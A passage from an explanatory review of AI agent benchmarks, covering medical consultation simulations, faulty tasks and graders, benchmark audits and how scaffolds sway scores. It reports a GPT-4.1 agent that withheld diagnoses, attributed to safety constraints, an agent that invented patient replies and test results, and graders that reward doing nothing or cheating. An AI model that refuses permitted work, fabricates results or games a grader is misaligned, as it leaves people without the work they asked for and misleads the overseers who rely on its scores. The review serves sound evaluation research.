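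Newer models can also abandon a correct diagnosis as a case develops. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tracked models over successive rounds in each of 20 cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the right diagnosis in ten of its 19 completed cases after the first round but in only four after the third. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 12 of 20 to 16, although it also abandoned three correct diagnoses.

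The model that plays the patient may also matter. With GPT-4 as the doctor, 52% of cases were solved with a GPT-4 patient, 48% with a GPT-3.5 patient and 46% with a Mixtral patient. The six-point difference is about 13 cases and could be due to chance, but the dialogues suggest that a GPT-4 patient may give the doctor more information. When asked about muscle twitching, a GPT-3.5 patient only restated the question as a denial. A GPT-4 patient, asked about recent infections, mentioned two colds and a stomach bug.

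Later research gives mixed evidence on how much results depend on the simulated patient. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) cites a study called PULSE-CARE, which found that scores changed substantially with a different patient simulator. Fang and colleagues tried four patient models on 50 of their cases and found that the ranking of eight doctor models stayed fairly stable. Both findings can be true, since a talkative patient may help every doctor about equally, which would change a score such as "52% of patients" but not the ranking.

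Small samples make some of AgentClinic's detailed comparisons unreliable. In emergency medicine, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 by 41.9% to 32.3%, but with around 29 cases per specialty, the difference is about three patients. GPT-4 scored 51.6% in the main experiment but 40.2% in English in the language experiment, which had 107 cases per language. Larger differences deserve more weight, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average of 48.4% across the seven languages compared with GPT-4's 20.9%.

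The experiments with instructed biases are also hard to interpret because GPT-4 did not always follow the instruction. In 25 of 215 dialogues about gender bias, it openly refused to play the biased role. The instructed biases lowered GPT-4's accuracy by at most four points, while Mixtral's fell from 37% to 29% when the doctor had a cognitive bias. GPT-4's smaller drop may reflect these refusals as well as any greater resistance to bias. A model that refuses to act out a prejudice may also still have prejudices that the experiment did not test.

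After each consultation, the simulated patients also rated the doctor from 1 to 10. Patients instructed to distrust the doctor often gave low ratings, especially those biased about the doctor's education. This result is partly circular, because the same instruction affected both the conversation and the rating. The ratings show how GPT-4 portrays a distrustful patient, which may not match how real patients behave.

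### How good are the comparisons with real doctors?

Three physicians took the same test under the same conditions and solved 54 ± 28.5% of the exam cases. Taken at face value, that range runs from 25.5% to 82.5% and includes the scores of eight of the 11 models. Doctors could be far better or far worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Schmidgall and colleagues warn against generalizing from so few people, and the result gives almost no support to a claim that Claude "beat doctors" on AgentClinic.

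The physicians also worked in an unnatural setting, because they couldn't see the patient and had to conduct the whole consultation in text with a language model. A better baseline would need many more physicians and a way to measure how much the format hurt their performance.

Three clinicians also rated the realism of 20 dialogues on a scale from 1 to 10. On average, they gave the doctor 6.2, the patient 6.7, the measurement model 6.3 and the doctor's empathy 5.8. Judging by their initials, all three co-wrote the paper, so their ratings are hardly independent. More usefully, they noted that some patients talked too much and repeated the doctor's questions, and that the doctor tended to ask about symptoms without a welcoming question first. They also noted that the measurement model sometimes left out values the doctor needed, including the clotting factors in one case.

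### Might the models have known the answers?

The exam questions and the journal's image challenges were public before AgentClinic used them, so they may be in the models' training data. A model that has memorized a question could identify the case from a few symptoms and name the disease with little investigation, and AgentClinic would still give it full marks.

Schmidgall and colleagues argue that turning a question into a conversation makes memorized answers less useful, and they point to the weak relationship between exam and clinic scores. Memorization evidently didn't help most models much. But they acknowledge that it may still have helped with some cases, or helped some models more than others.

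A case's write-up can also give away the answer, even to a model that has never seen the case. Benchmark developers often base cases on discharge summaries, which doctors write once the diagnosis is known. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of this using emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records that AgentClinic also uses. They gave four language models two descriptions of each patient, one based on the discharge summary and one based on what the hospital had recorded by the time the patient arrived. The models' average accuracy was 39.7% with the first and 25.4% with the second.

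Deleting disease names from the summaries did not change the gap. The summaries still contained words that hinted at the diagnosis, such as "melena", the black stools that bleeding in the gut can cause. Some of the extra accuracy is legitimate, because a doctor in the emergency room would have heard part of the story from the patient, and the arrival records don't include that conversation. Zhu and colleagues therefore call the 14-point gap an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

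They didn't run this test on AgentClinic, whose doctor starts with only a short brief. But AgentClinic's patient follows a script that somebody prepared knowing the diagnosis. A real patient with a clot might spend ten minutes on an old back injury and forget to mention the flight. An exam question has little room for such distractions, so a patient based on one will probably mention few.

### A simulation in which the patient can get worse

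An experiment at the Wharton School tested treatment under time pressure, which AgentClinic leaves out. Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, connected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to BodyInteract, a commercial simulator for training medical staff. The agent used the same screen and menus as a human player, and could also listen to the patient's lungs and look at scans. Time kept running while the agent processed each step, and untreated patients could deteriorate.

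The researchers ran the agent 60 times on each of four cases and compared its results with 14,691 runs by students. In one case, a patient at home had low blood sugar, which the agent resolved every time and the students resolved 94.9% of the time. The other three were emergency room cases of pneumonia, stroke and heart failure.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia: completed the case | 88.3% | 77.8% |
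| Pneumonia: correct diagnosis | 55% | 94% |
| All three emergencies: completed the case | 95.0% | 89.3% |
| All three emergencies: correct diagnosis | 82.8% | 83.6% |
| All three emergencies: average time | 303 seconds | 484 seconds |
| All three emergencies: recommended conversation steps taken | 22% | 62% |

The pneumonia results depend heavily on what counts as success. The agent usually gave the treatment needed to complete the case, including oxygen, antibiotics and fluids. But when it then had to pick the main diagnosis from four options, it often chose sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that pneumonia can cause. In its written reasoning, it agreed that the patient had pneumonia but argued that sepsis fitted better. AgentClinic's moderator would have to mark this wrong, since sepsis and pneumonia aren't the same disease. BodyInteract still counts the case as completed because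 the patient is stable and a lung specialist has taken over.

The comparison with students is much more reliable than AgentClinic's comparison with three doctors, but it isn't entirely fair to either side. About 79% of the students' emergency runs were of the stroke case, which was the easiest for them. Adjusting for this increases the agent's lead in completed cases from about six points to 20. But the software pressed buttons for the agent as soon as it named them, while people had to navigate the menus. An experienced emergency physician, whom the researchers used as their gold standard, ran out of time on the heart-failure case, probably for this reason.

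The agent also ordered more tests than that physician. In the two emergency cases that the physician completed, the agent's tests cost about $660 per run, compared with $346 for the physician's. AgentClinic can't detect such waste, because every test takes the doctor one turn, whether it is a temperature reading or an MRI scan.

### What does a score of 1.4% measure?

Liu, Carrero and colleagues reran AgentClinic with newer models in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (February 2026). They used GPT-4o-mini for the patient, the measurements and the moderator. On 214 of the exam cases, Meta's Llama-4 solved 51.4%, Alibaba's Qwen-3 solved 37.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 1.4%, or three cases. MedGemma, a Google model with medical training, never gave a diagnosis.

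GPT-4.1's low score on AgentClinic probably wasn't due to a lack of medical knowledge. In the same study, Liu and colleagues tested it on MedAgentsBench, a set of difficult medical questions, and it answered 28.8% correctly, more than Llama-4's 23.2%. The older GPT-4 had also solved about half of AgentClinic's exam cases.

In the image cases, GPT-4.1's main problem was failing to give a diagnosis. It reached the end of the consultation without one in 93.3% of cases when it saw the image at the start, and in 94.1% when it had to request the image. It gave about 15 diagnoses in 240 attempts, and seven were correct. Llama-4 gave a diagnosis in more than nine cases in ten and was right in 66 of its 240 attempts. The few cases GPT-4.1 answered may have been easy ones, but they give no sign that it can't diagnose.

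Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-4.1's results to "internal safety constraints". That is plausible, since a company might well train a model to be reluctant to diagnose people. But GPT-4.1 used an average of 16,553 tokens per exam case, more than Llama-4's 14,576, so it evidently didn't refuse at the start and stop. It may have kept asking reasonable questions until its turns ran out, or given an opinion without the phrase that the scaffold recognizes as a final answer, and the transcripts would show which.

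The 1.4% is therefore best read as how often GPT-4.1 delivered a correct diagnosis in this scaffold. It doesn't measure medical skill, just as AgentBench's format errors didn't measure knowledge of SQL. A hospital that installed this exact system would still have a problem, but it might be able to solve it by rewriting a prompt. KlinikeBench's scaffold addresses the problem by prompting the agent to record a diagnosis when it reaches the turn limit. Because no diagnosis and a wrong diagnosis are very different failures for a patient, another remedy is to report missing answers separately from wrong ones, as Liu and colleagues do.

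They mainly wanted to know whether more elaborate scaffolds help. They tested OpenManus, an open-source agent system with a web browser and other tools, using Llama-4 as the underlying model.

| System | Exam cases solved | Tokens per case | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 alone | 51.4% | 14,576 | 32.2 |
| OpenManus, unmodified | 48.1% | 92,954 | 39.0 |
| OpenManus with a physician-assistant prompt | 56.5% | 142,316 | 54.6 |
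| The same, with encouragement to use tools | 60.3% | 168,957 | 68.9 |

The best version solved 19 more cases than Llama-4 alone but used almost 12 times as many tokens. Neither this gain nor the gains on the hospital cases were statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish whether such systems help a little or not at all. An improvement of this size would still be useful if it were real. The unmodified version did slightly worse than Llama-4 alone, which suggests that the medical instructions mattered at least as much as the tools.

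Any gain might not be due entirely to better medical reasoning. The best version searched the web 2,049 times during the exam cases, and licensing-exam questions are easy to find online, so some searches could have turned up the case itself.

In 208 of the 214 exam cases, the unmodified version of OpenManus also invented a patient's reply or a test result in its reasoning. A filter stopped most of these inventions from influencing what the agent said to the patient, but in 149 cases at least one got through. Accuracy was not significantly lower in those cases. AgentClinic's score would not have shown these inventions, because an agent that invents a test result and guesses the right disease gets the same mark as one that orders the test and reaches the same diagnosis.

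### Treatment, follow-up and the 2026 models

An AgentClinic consultation ends when the doctor names a disease, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the doctor would choose a safe treatment. GPAgentBench-2K scores diagnosis and treatment separately. Claude Opus 4.7 got 70.0 for diagnosis and 46.0 for treatment, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 66.8 and 41.6. GPT-5.4 had the lowest diagnosis score of the three, 64.1, but the highest treatment score, 53.2.

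The patient in AgentClinic also never comes back for a follow-up, and the condition doesn't change during the consultation. Real doctors often treat the most likely cause and ask the patient to return if that doesn't help, so an uncertain first diagnosis can be good practice. Each case has only one correct diagnosis. Liu and colleagues point out that real patients' accounts can be incomplete or contradict themselves, and that patients may have several complaints at once. An agent might then have to work out, for example, that a patient's chest pain and rash are unrelated.

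The doctor agent receives the findings of a physical examination as text from the measurement model instead of examining the patient itself. Someone has already made those findings, so the agent never has to notice a swollen leg or decide whether a faint sound in the lungs is abnormal.

As of December 2026, there appear to be no published AgentClinic scores for the year's leading models. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) included AgentClinic among 30 medical benchmarks and tested models up to GPT-5.2, but its main rankings combine results from many benchmarks. Studies with real patients and doctors are separate from AgentClinic, as are benchmarks such as MedAgentBench, which tests work with electronic health records.

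KlinikeBench gives the best idea of what newer models can do in a simulated consultation. GPT-4o, which had struggled on AgentClinic, diagnosed 66.4% of KlinikeBench's patients correctly, compared with 87.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.7% for Claude Opus 5. These scores aren't directly comparable to AgentClinic scores, because KlinikeBench uses different cases that are probably easier for these models. But Claude Opus 5's lead of 24 points over GPT-4o on the same cases is large.

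Fang and colleagues also check how the agent reached its diagnosis. To pass a case, the agent must name the right disease, raise every topic the clinician listed as essential, carry out every required test or other action, and break none of the case's rules. Claude Opus 5 passed 29.4% of cases, the highest rate among 31 models, and GPT-6 Astra passed 24.3%. The required actions were the main difficulty. Claude Opus 5 covered 89.9% of the essential topics on average but completed all the required actions in only 44.1% of cases.

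Some of these failures would worry a supervising doctor, such as guessing the correct diagnosis without the test that would confirm it. Others may come from strict rules. A typical case has four essential topics and five required actions, and the agent fails the whole case if it omits one. If the patient mentions an allergy unprompted, the agent must still ask about allergies to get the credit, though a good doctor might not need to ask.

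## How common are faulty tasks and graders in agent benchmarks?

SWE-bench's faulty tests are not unusual. Since 2025, researchers have checked many other agent benchmarks and found tasks that no agent could complete, graders that reject correct work and graders that pass agents that do nothing. The broadest estimate is that about a fifth of the tasks in agent benchmarks have a serious fault, but the share varies greatly between benchmarks, and the estimate comes from an AI auditor that makes many mistakes.

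### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in 2025 to help developers find such faults before release. They listed 78 benchmarks that had appeared in eight AI companies' model announcements between January 2024 and March 2025 or had won awards at academic conferences. They then studied 17 of the agent benchmarks among them. The checklist is based on the good practices and mistakes they found, published criticism, and their own experience of building benchmarks.

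The checklist has three parts. One has ten items on task validity, including whether the environment stays the same after release, whether the agent is prevented from accessing the answers, and whether a program can solve every task automatically, which would prove that the tasks are possible.

The items on outcome validity depend on the type of grader. If the grader runs tests, someone should have verified them. If it is an LLM judge, the developers should have measured how often it agrees with people. If it compares the environment's final state with a set of target states, the set should include every state a successful agent could leave behind.

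The last 13 items are about reporting, including whether the developers discuss known flaws, give the statistical uncertainty of the scores and publish the result of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten of the 17 benchmarks. Seven fell short on task validity, seven on outcome validity and all ten on reporting. Only Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, met every applicable item for both task and outcome validity.

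These counts sound worse than they are, because a benchmark fails if it misses a single item. MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, failed on task validity only because its prompt doesn't give the versions of tools such as Python. A benchmark can also meet every item and still have serious faults. SWE-bench Verified got full marks for task validity, partly because human programmers had already solved every issue, but OpenAI later found such faults in 82 of its 500 tasks. The checklist is therefore a better measure of whether developers took sensible precautions than of how many tasks are broken.

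### An agent that does nothing

The checklist's most striking example is τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a test of customer service that the AI company Sierra released in June 2024. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model, and looks up and changes records in a database, following a written policy. At the end, the grader compares the database with the correct final version. In some tasks, it also checks that the agent told the customer a particular fact.

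Some customers ask for something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent checks the booking and refuses, so the correct final database is the same as the original. An agent that ends the conversation immediately also leaves the database unchanged, so the grader passes it. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed fewer of the airline tasks (35%).

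An agent that checks the ticket and politely refuses has earned its pass, so the 38 points a do-nothing agent would get aren't undeserved in every airline score. The flaw also matters less for high scores. An agent that scores 90% must have earned at least 52 of the 62 points that a do-nothing agent misses, or about 84% of them, but GPT-4o's 35% could in principle have come entirely from tasks that required no action.

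In their main text, Zhu and colleagues call the flaw a failure of task validity, because an agent can pass without understanding the airline's rules. But in their detailed assessment, they count it under outcome validity and give τ-bench full marks for task validity. Either classification can be right, depending on whether the task is to leave the booking alone or to tell the customer why it can't be changed.

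Sierra could have found the problem by running a do-nothing agent, which takes almost no effort. But nine of the ten benchmarks had no published result for any trivial agent.

### How far off were the scores?

Zhu and colleagues also estimated the effect of faults in other benchmarks, including CVE-Bench, which was not among the ten. Some of them had built CVE-Bench and used the checklist to repair it.

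| Benchmark | What the agent does | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Completes tasks on copies of websites | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| KernelBench | Writes fast code for graphics chips | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | Attacks web applications with known security flaws | About 33 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks only | Operates a web browser on a desktop computer | 28 points too low |
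| SWE-Lancer | Fixes bugs and adds features to software | Up to 100 points too high |

Most of the causes were ordinary. KernelBench tested code on too narrow a range of inputs, and CVE-Bench counted some attempted attacks as successful. OSWorld's Chrome tasks relied on live websites, and changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks.

These figures are not directly comparable. The figure for SWE-Lancer is the score an agent could get by cheating, and Zhu and colleagues don't report that any agent did so. The figures for KernelBench and OSWorld come from systems attempting the tasks, so they are better evidence of how wrong an ordinary score can be.

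### An AI audit of 34,285 tasks

Ten popular benchmarks are a small sample, and checking tasks by hand is slow. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model read each task's instructions, environment and grader, and had to cite a file as evidence for each fault. A "major" fault was one that made the task unsolvable, according to the model.

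The auditor found major faults in 25.7% of all tasks. The share was 20.6% in the 23 benchmarks of agents and tool use, 14.1% in coding benchmarks and 41.5% in medical ones. Environment faults were more common in tasks with complicated environments. Mathematics questions had almost no environment faults, and their main problem was ambiguous wording.

To test the auditor's reliability, Wang and colleagues compared its findings with repairs that Terminal-Bench 2's developers had made independently. The auditor, here running on the slightly older Opus 4.6, found 14 of the 21 faults that the developers had fixed. Those 14 made up 58% of its findings on the repaired tasks. Some of its other findings may be real faults that the developers missed.

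If these rates also held for the agent benchmarks in the large audit, false alarms and missed faults would roughly cancel out, and correcting for both would change the 20.6% to about 18% (20.6% × 0.58 ÷ 0.67). This is only a rough check, because the rates count individual findings, not tasks, and because on Terminal-Bench the auditor could also read recordings of agents' attempts, which it didn't have in the large audit.

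### How many recorded failures are real?

Recordings allow a more direct test, because reviewers can see what the agent did and decide whether the grader was right. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software.

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently reviewed each attempt, including its screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the attempts without seeing the models' answers. The 104 included all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the reason for failure.

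| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Agent really failed | Grader was wrong | Task was broken | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

In 16 cases, the agent completed the task but the grader marked it as failed. One WebArena agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but its answer didn't match the expected text. One broken task was to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. In AssistantBench, which uses the live web, agents ran into search engines that had stopped working or required proof that the user was human.

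The 23 wrong failures are 15.3% of the sample, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. The estimate also varies by reviewer. On the 104 attempts that everyone reviewed, the share of wrong failures was 20.2% and 13.5% according to the two human groups, and 13.5% and 7.7% according to the two models. The samples for each benchmark are too small to show that WorkArena's grader is better than the others.

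If an agent scores 40% and its failures resemble those in the sample, the grader would be wrong on 10.7% of the 60% of tasks it marked as failed, so the agent's score should be about six points higher. However, Dong and colleagues didn't review any passes, and correcting undeserved passes would lower the score.

Faulty tasks and graders also tend to cause a larger share of an agent's failures as agents improve. If five tasks in a hundred are impossible, they make up a tenth of the failures of an agent that fails 50 tasks, but half the failures of an agent that fails ten.

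### Tools that report work they haven't done

The tools that a benchmark gives the agent can also be faulty. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, turned each tool's description into a "contract", a list of conditions that a program can check. For example, one tool, according to its description, adds mobile data only to active phone lines. The program calls the tool on a suspended line, compares the environment before and after, and reports a violation if the data was added.

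The researchers examined 34 tools in four benchmarks and confirmed seven defects in the tools and one in a grader. The clearest case is MedAgentBench, where they read the code by hand.

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can do routine work with electronic health records. Two physicians wrote 300 tasks for a simulated record system with data from 100 anonymized patients. Half of the tasks only require finding information, such as a patient's latest magnesium level, and the rest require changing the records, for example by entering a blood pressure reading or ordering a drug. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall score in 2025, 69.67%, with 85.33% on finding information and 54.00% on changing records.

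Jiang and colleagues never send agents' changes to the record system, because it takes about 90 seconds to start and restarting it after every change would have slowed testing. When an agent submits a change, the software checks that the request is readable and returns the message "POST request accepted and executed successfully," even though the patient's record hasn't changed. Jiang and colleagues describe this shortcut in their paper but not in the agent's instructions.

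The grader then checks the request that the agent sent, but not whether the entry is in the record. MedAgentBench's score for changing records is therefore the share of tasks in which the agent wrote the right request. That is a large part of the skill, but the benchmark can't test whether an agent notices that an order failed to go through. It might also confuse an agent that reads the record back and finds its entry missing. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't claim that any published score is wrong as a result.

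The faulty phone tool is in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. When the researchers called it on a suspended line, it added 40 gigabytes of data and billed the customer $80. They built 1,120 sequences of actions that included this mistake. The grader passed all of them before the researchers repaired the tool and failed all of them afterward. But none of the benchmark's reference solutions uses the tool on an inactive line, so the fault may rarely affect a real score.

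Bellibatlu and colleagues then checked all 25 tools that change the environment in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents' security. At least five don't work as described. According to one tool's description, a cancelled event disappears from the calendar, but the event still shows up. The true number could be higher, because the checking program missed most of the defects they planted to test it.

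### Can the errors be multiplied?

If the tasks, the simulated users and the graders can all be faulty, a natural question is how much a score is worth after all three. In *Measurement Without Validity*, published in August 2026, William Caban of the software company Red Hat proposes multiplying the reliability of each stage:

*V* ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃

Here *V*₁ is how well the tasks represent the ability, *V*₂ is how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and *V*₃ is how well the judge agrees with an independent reference. Each is between 0 and 1. If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the signal, 42% of the original signal is left (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42).

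Caban estimates some of these values for τ-bench's retail tasks. *V*₁ is 0.62, because an agent that does nothing passes 38% of tasks. *V*₂ is 0.88 for speakers of standard American English and 0.80 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, because an earlier study with real people found that results from simulated customers had calibration errors of 11.7% and 20.3% for these groups, respectively.

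There is no value for *V*₃ because Caban measures it by the agreement between judges, and τ-bench's grader is a fixed rule that always gives the same result for the same output, even when it is wrong. The measure would make sense for an LLM judge like AgentClinic's. Without *V*₃, Caban doesn't calculate a total for any benchmark. But the first two values for standard American English multiply to 0.62 × 0.88 ≈ 0.55, which according to the model is the highest total τ-bench could get, even with a perfect grader.

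That figure uses the 38% from the airline tasks, but the row is for retail tasks. A do-nothing agent passes only 6% of the retail tasks, and using that rate would raise the result to 0.94 × 0.88 ≈ 0.83.

The multiplication also assumes that the faults are independent. Suppose that one fault spoils 38% of tasks and another spoils 12%. If the faults are unrelated, about 55% of the tasks are sound. If they never affect the same task, only 50% are sound, and if the second fault affects only tasks that the first also spoils, 62% are. The product is therefore not a true upper limit. Caban acknowledges that independence is an approximation and calls the formula a conceptual model, but warns only that the real value could be lower. The formula also cannot represent errors that cancel out, such as an undeserved pass and an undeserved failure.

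Other rows use figures that measure something other than the share of faulty tasks. SWE-bench gets a *V*₁ of 0.59 because the corrections in *UTBoost* changed 41% of the positions on its leaderboard. That 41% is also for SWE-bench Lite, but an appendix to Zhu and colleagues' paper mistakenly attributes it to SWE-bench Verified. Counting the 26 Verified tasks with insufficient tests would give a *V*₁ of 0.95, although this leaves out tests that are too strict. OSWorld's 0.72 comes from a single group of tasks on which scores were too low.

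Caban notes that Zhu and colleagues classify the SWE-bench and OSWorld faults as grading problems, whereas in the model they are task problems. Caban considers τ-bench the only row where the two classifications agree, but Zhu and colleagues also put that fault under grading in their detailed assessment. It is reasonable to expect errors at several stages to add up, but these numbers are too weak to justify discounting any score.

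### What developers have repaired

Defenders of agent benchmarks can argue that audits are how benchmarks improve, and many developers have acted on them. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks in version 2.1, released in May. One task's instructions had specified one dialect of the database language SQL, while its tests required another. Many of the repairs began with reports from users, and an audit by the Chinese company Z.AI contributed to 11 of them. Each task in the benchmark could be solved by at least one of the agents tested afterwards.

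τ-bench has needed more work. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Some answer keys were wrong, and others required the agent to break the airline's own policy, according to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which describes a version with only the other 26 tasks. Sierra has since corrected its airline, retail and telecom tasks using an audit by Amazon and repairs from Anthropic and others, as Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement explains. systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* article dates the new version to March 2026.

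Repaired benchmarks can still have faults. The 57 OSWorld failures that Dong and colleagues reviewed came from OSWorld-Verified, which its developers had already corrected, yet ten were not the agent's fault. In October 2026, *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of τ-bench, still had to correct the scoring of empty responses. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, had ended half of its airline trials with an empty response.

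Some faults also go unreported for a long time. Bellibatlu and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of MedAgentBench, τ²-bench and AgentDojo on September 12, 2026, more than a year after the MedAgentBench paper appeared. They couldn't report the fault in the fourth benchmark, MM-ToolSandbox, because it doesn't accept outside reports. Fixing a benchmark doesn't change the scores that companies have already published, so the difference between an old score and a new one may be partly due to the fix.

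### Do the rankings survive?

Another reply is that rankings can survive, as long as the faults affect every agent about equally. Often they don't.

BIRD, one of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, asks agents to turn questions into database queries. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected a sample of its tasks and reran 16 agents. The agents' scores changed by between −7% and +31% in relative terms, and their ranking changed considerably. The agent CHESS gained the most, rising from 62% to 81%.

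Zhu and colleagues had already estimated that, with almost 12% of BIRD's reference answers wrong, the top-ranked agent's true rank could be anywhere from first to 13th. They assumed that errors turn passes into failures at the same rate as failures into passes, which would make the leading agents' scores too high. In the later study, however, 12 of the 16 agents scored higher after the corrections, so BIRD's errors had mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong.

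Faulty tasks can also make strong agents look more similar than they are. *J-tau* found that repairing tasks raised strong models' scores substantially, because impossible tasks had capped them. Wang and colleagues found that leaving out the tasks their auditor had flagged raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some rankings. This second result is weaker evidence, since scores would also rise if the auditor had mistaken some hard tasks for broken ones.

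A fault that rewards a particular habit, such as giving an empty response, can raise a weak model's score without helping stronger models, so even a large gap between agents may be misleading.

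## What does a single success rate hide?

Even if every task is sound and every grader is right, a success rate describes one model in one scaffold, usually on a single run. It leaves out what the agent spent, whether it would succeed again and what it did to reach its answer. Two agents with the same score can differ a lot in all of these.

### One model in several scaffolds

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in two scaffolds, ten times for each combination and setting. One scaffold was nano-agent, a minimal program that they wrote themselves. The other was R2E-Gym, which has more features. Two of the models had these average success rates:

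| Model | In nano-agent | In R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |

Someone who tested only in nano-agent would conclude that Devstral-2 was twice as good as DeepSWE, but in R2E-Gym the two were about tied. Chance can't explain this, because repeated runs of the same combination stayed within a few points of each other. DeepSWE's developers had trained it in R2E-Gym, which may have helped it there, but that doesn't explain why Devstral-2 lost 29 points.

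The same thing happens with current models. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, the two strongest models solved these numbers of tasks:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
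| The developer's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 31 | 35 |

Claude leads by eight percentage points in OpenHands but trails by 30 in PI. Only one run per task counted, so its five-task lead in OpenHands could be luck, but its drop from 36 tasks solved in OpenHands to 19 in PI is too large to be luck.

The trajectories suggest some mundane causes. PI sets no time limit on shell commands, so the agent gets stuck if a command never finishes. This happened in 34 runs on two of the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most commands. OpenHands stops a run when the agent repeats the same failing action, which ended 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 had kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. In openJiuwen, Kimi K3 got its best scores on all three benchmarks.

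A developer's own scaffold isn't always the best one for its model either. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on the other two benchmarks but not on Terminal-Bench, and Codex never gave GPT-6 Astra its highest score.

These effects are large compared with the improvements developers announce. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) puts the typical improvement at two to four points. It also notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

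Testing every model in one shared scaffold, as SWE-bench's website does, removes a difference between the agents, but that scaffold may still suit some models better than others. Testing each model in its best scaffold shows what a buyer could get, but credits the model with the scaffold designer's work. A claim that one model is better than another is therefore much stronger if it holds in several scaffolds. The evidence for GPT-6 Astra's lead on Terminal-Bench 4 is fairly good, because it led in four of the five rows above.

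*Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested ten models in seven scaffolds, gives mixed evidence on whether stronger models need less help from their scaffolds. Models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds when a score of 0.8 out of 1 counted as success (a correlation of −0.73), but not when only full marks counted (+0.16).

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 attempts that cost about $40,000. It also compared a general-purpose scaffold with scaffolds designed for particular benchmarks. With the same model, the specialized scaffold scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, and in nine of 12 on a benchmark for reproducing research results. So a high score may partly reflect how much effort went into preparing for that benchmark.

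A scaffold can even contain the answers. One scaffold that came with τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, shows the model example conversations, and Kapoor and colleagues found that these included tasks from the test. They discarded the runs, which had already cost about $1,000.

### When the scaffold does the work

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme case from their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. The agent must download pages of trade records from a simulated service that sometimes returns errors, duplicates and unwanted summary rows. It also has to retry after errors, clean up the records and submit them.

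On the published leaderboard, Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, while a script that used no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold retried, downloaded, removed duplicates and submitted by itself, so the models had almost nothing to decide. The grader also checked the format of the submission and the agent's own report instead of comparing the records with the correct ones. A set of invented records and the correct set both scored 0.987 out of 1.

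Zhang and colleagues then ran seven models, from Llama 3.3 70B to Claude Fable 5, with each combination of the old and new scaffold and the old and new grader:

| | Old grader (format and self-report) | New grader (correct records, F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold makes the decisions | All seven models score 0.987 | All seven models score 1.000 |
| Model makes the decisions | From 0.000 to 0.948 | From 0.000 to 1.000 |

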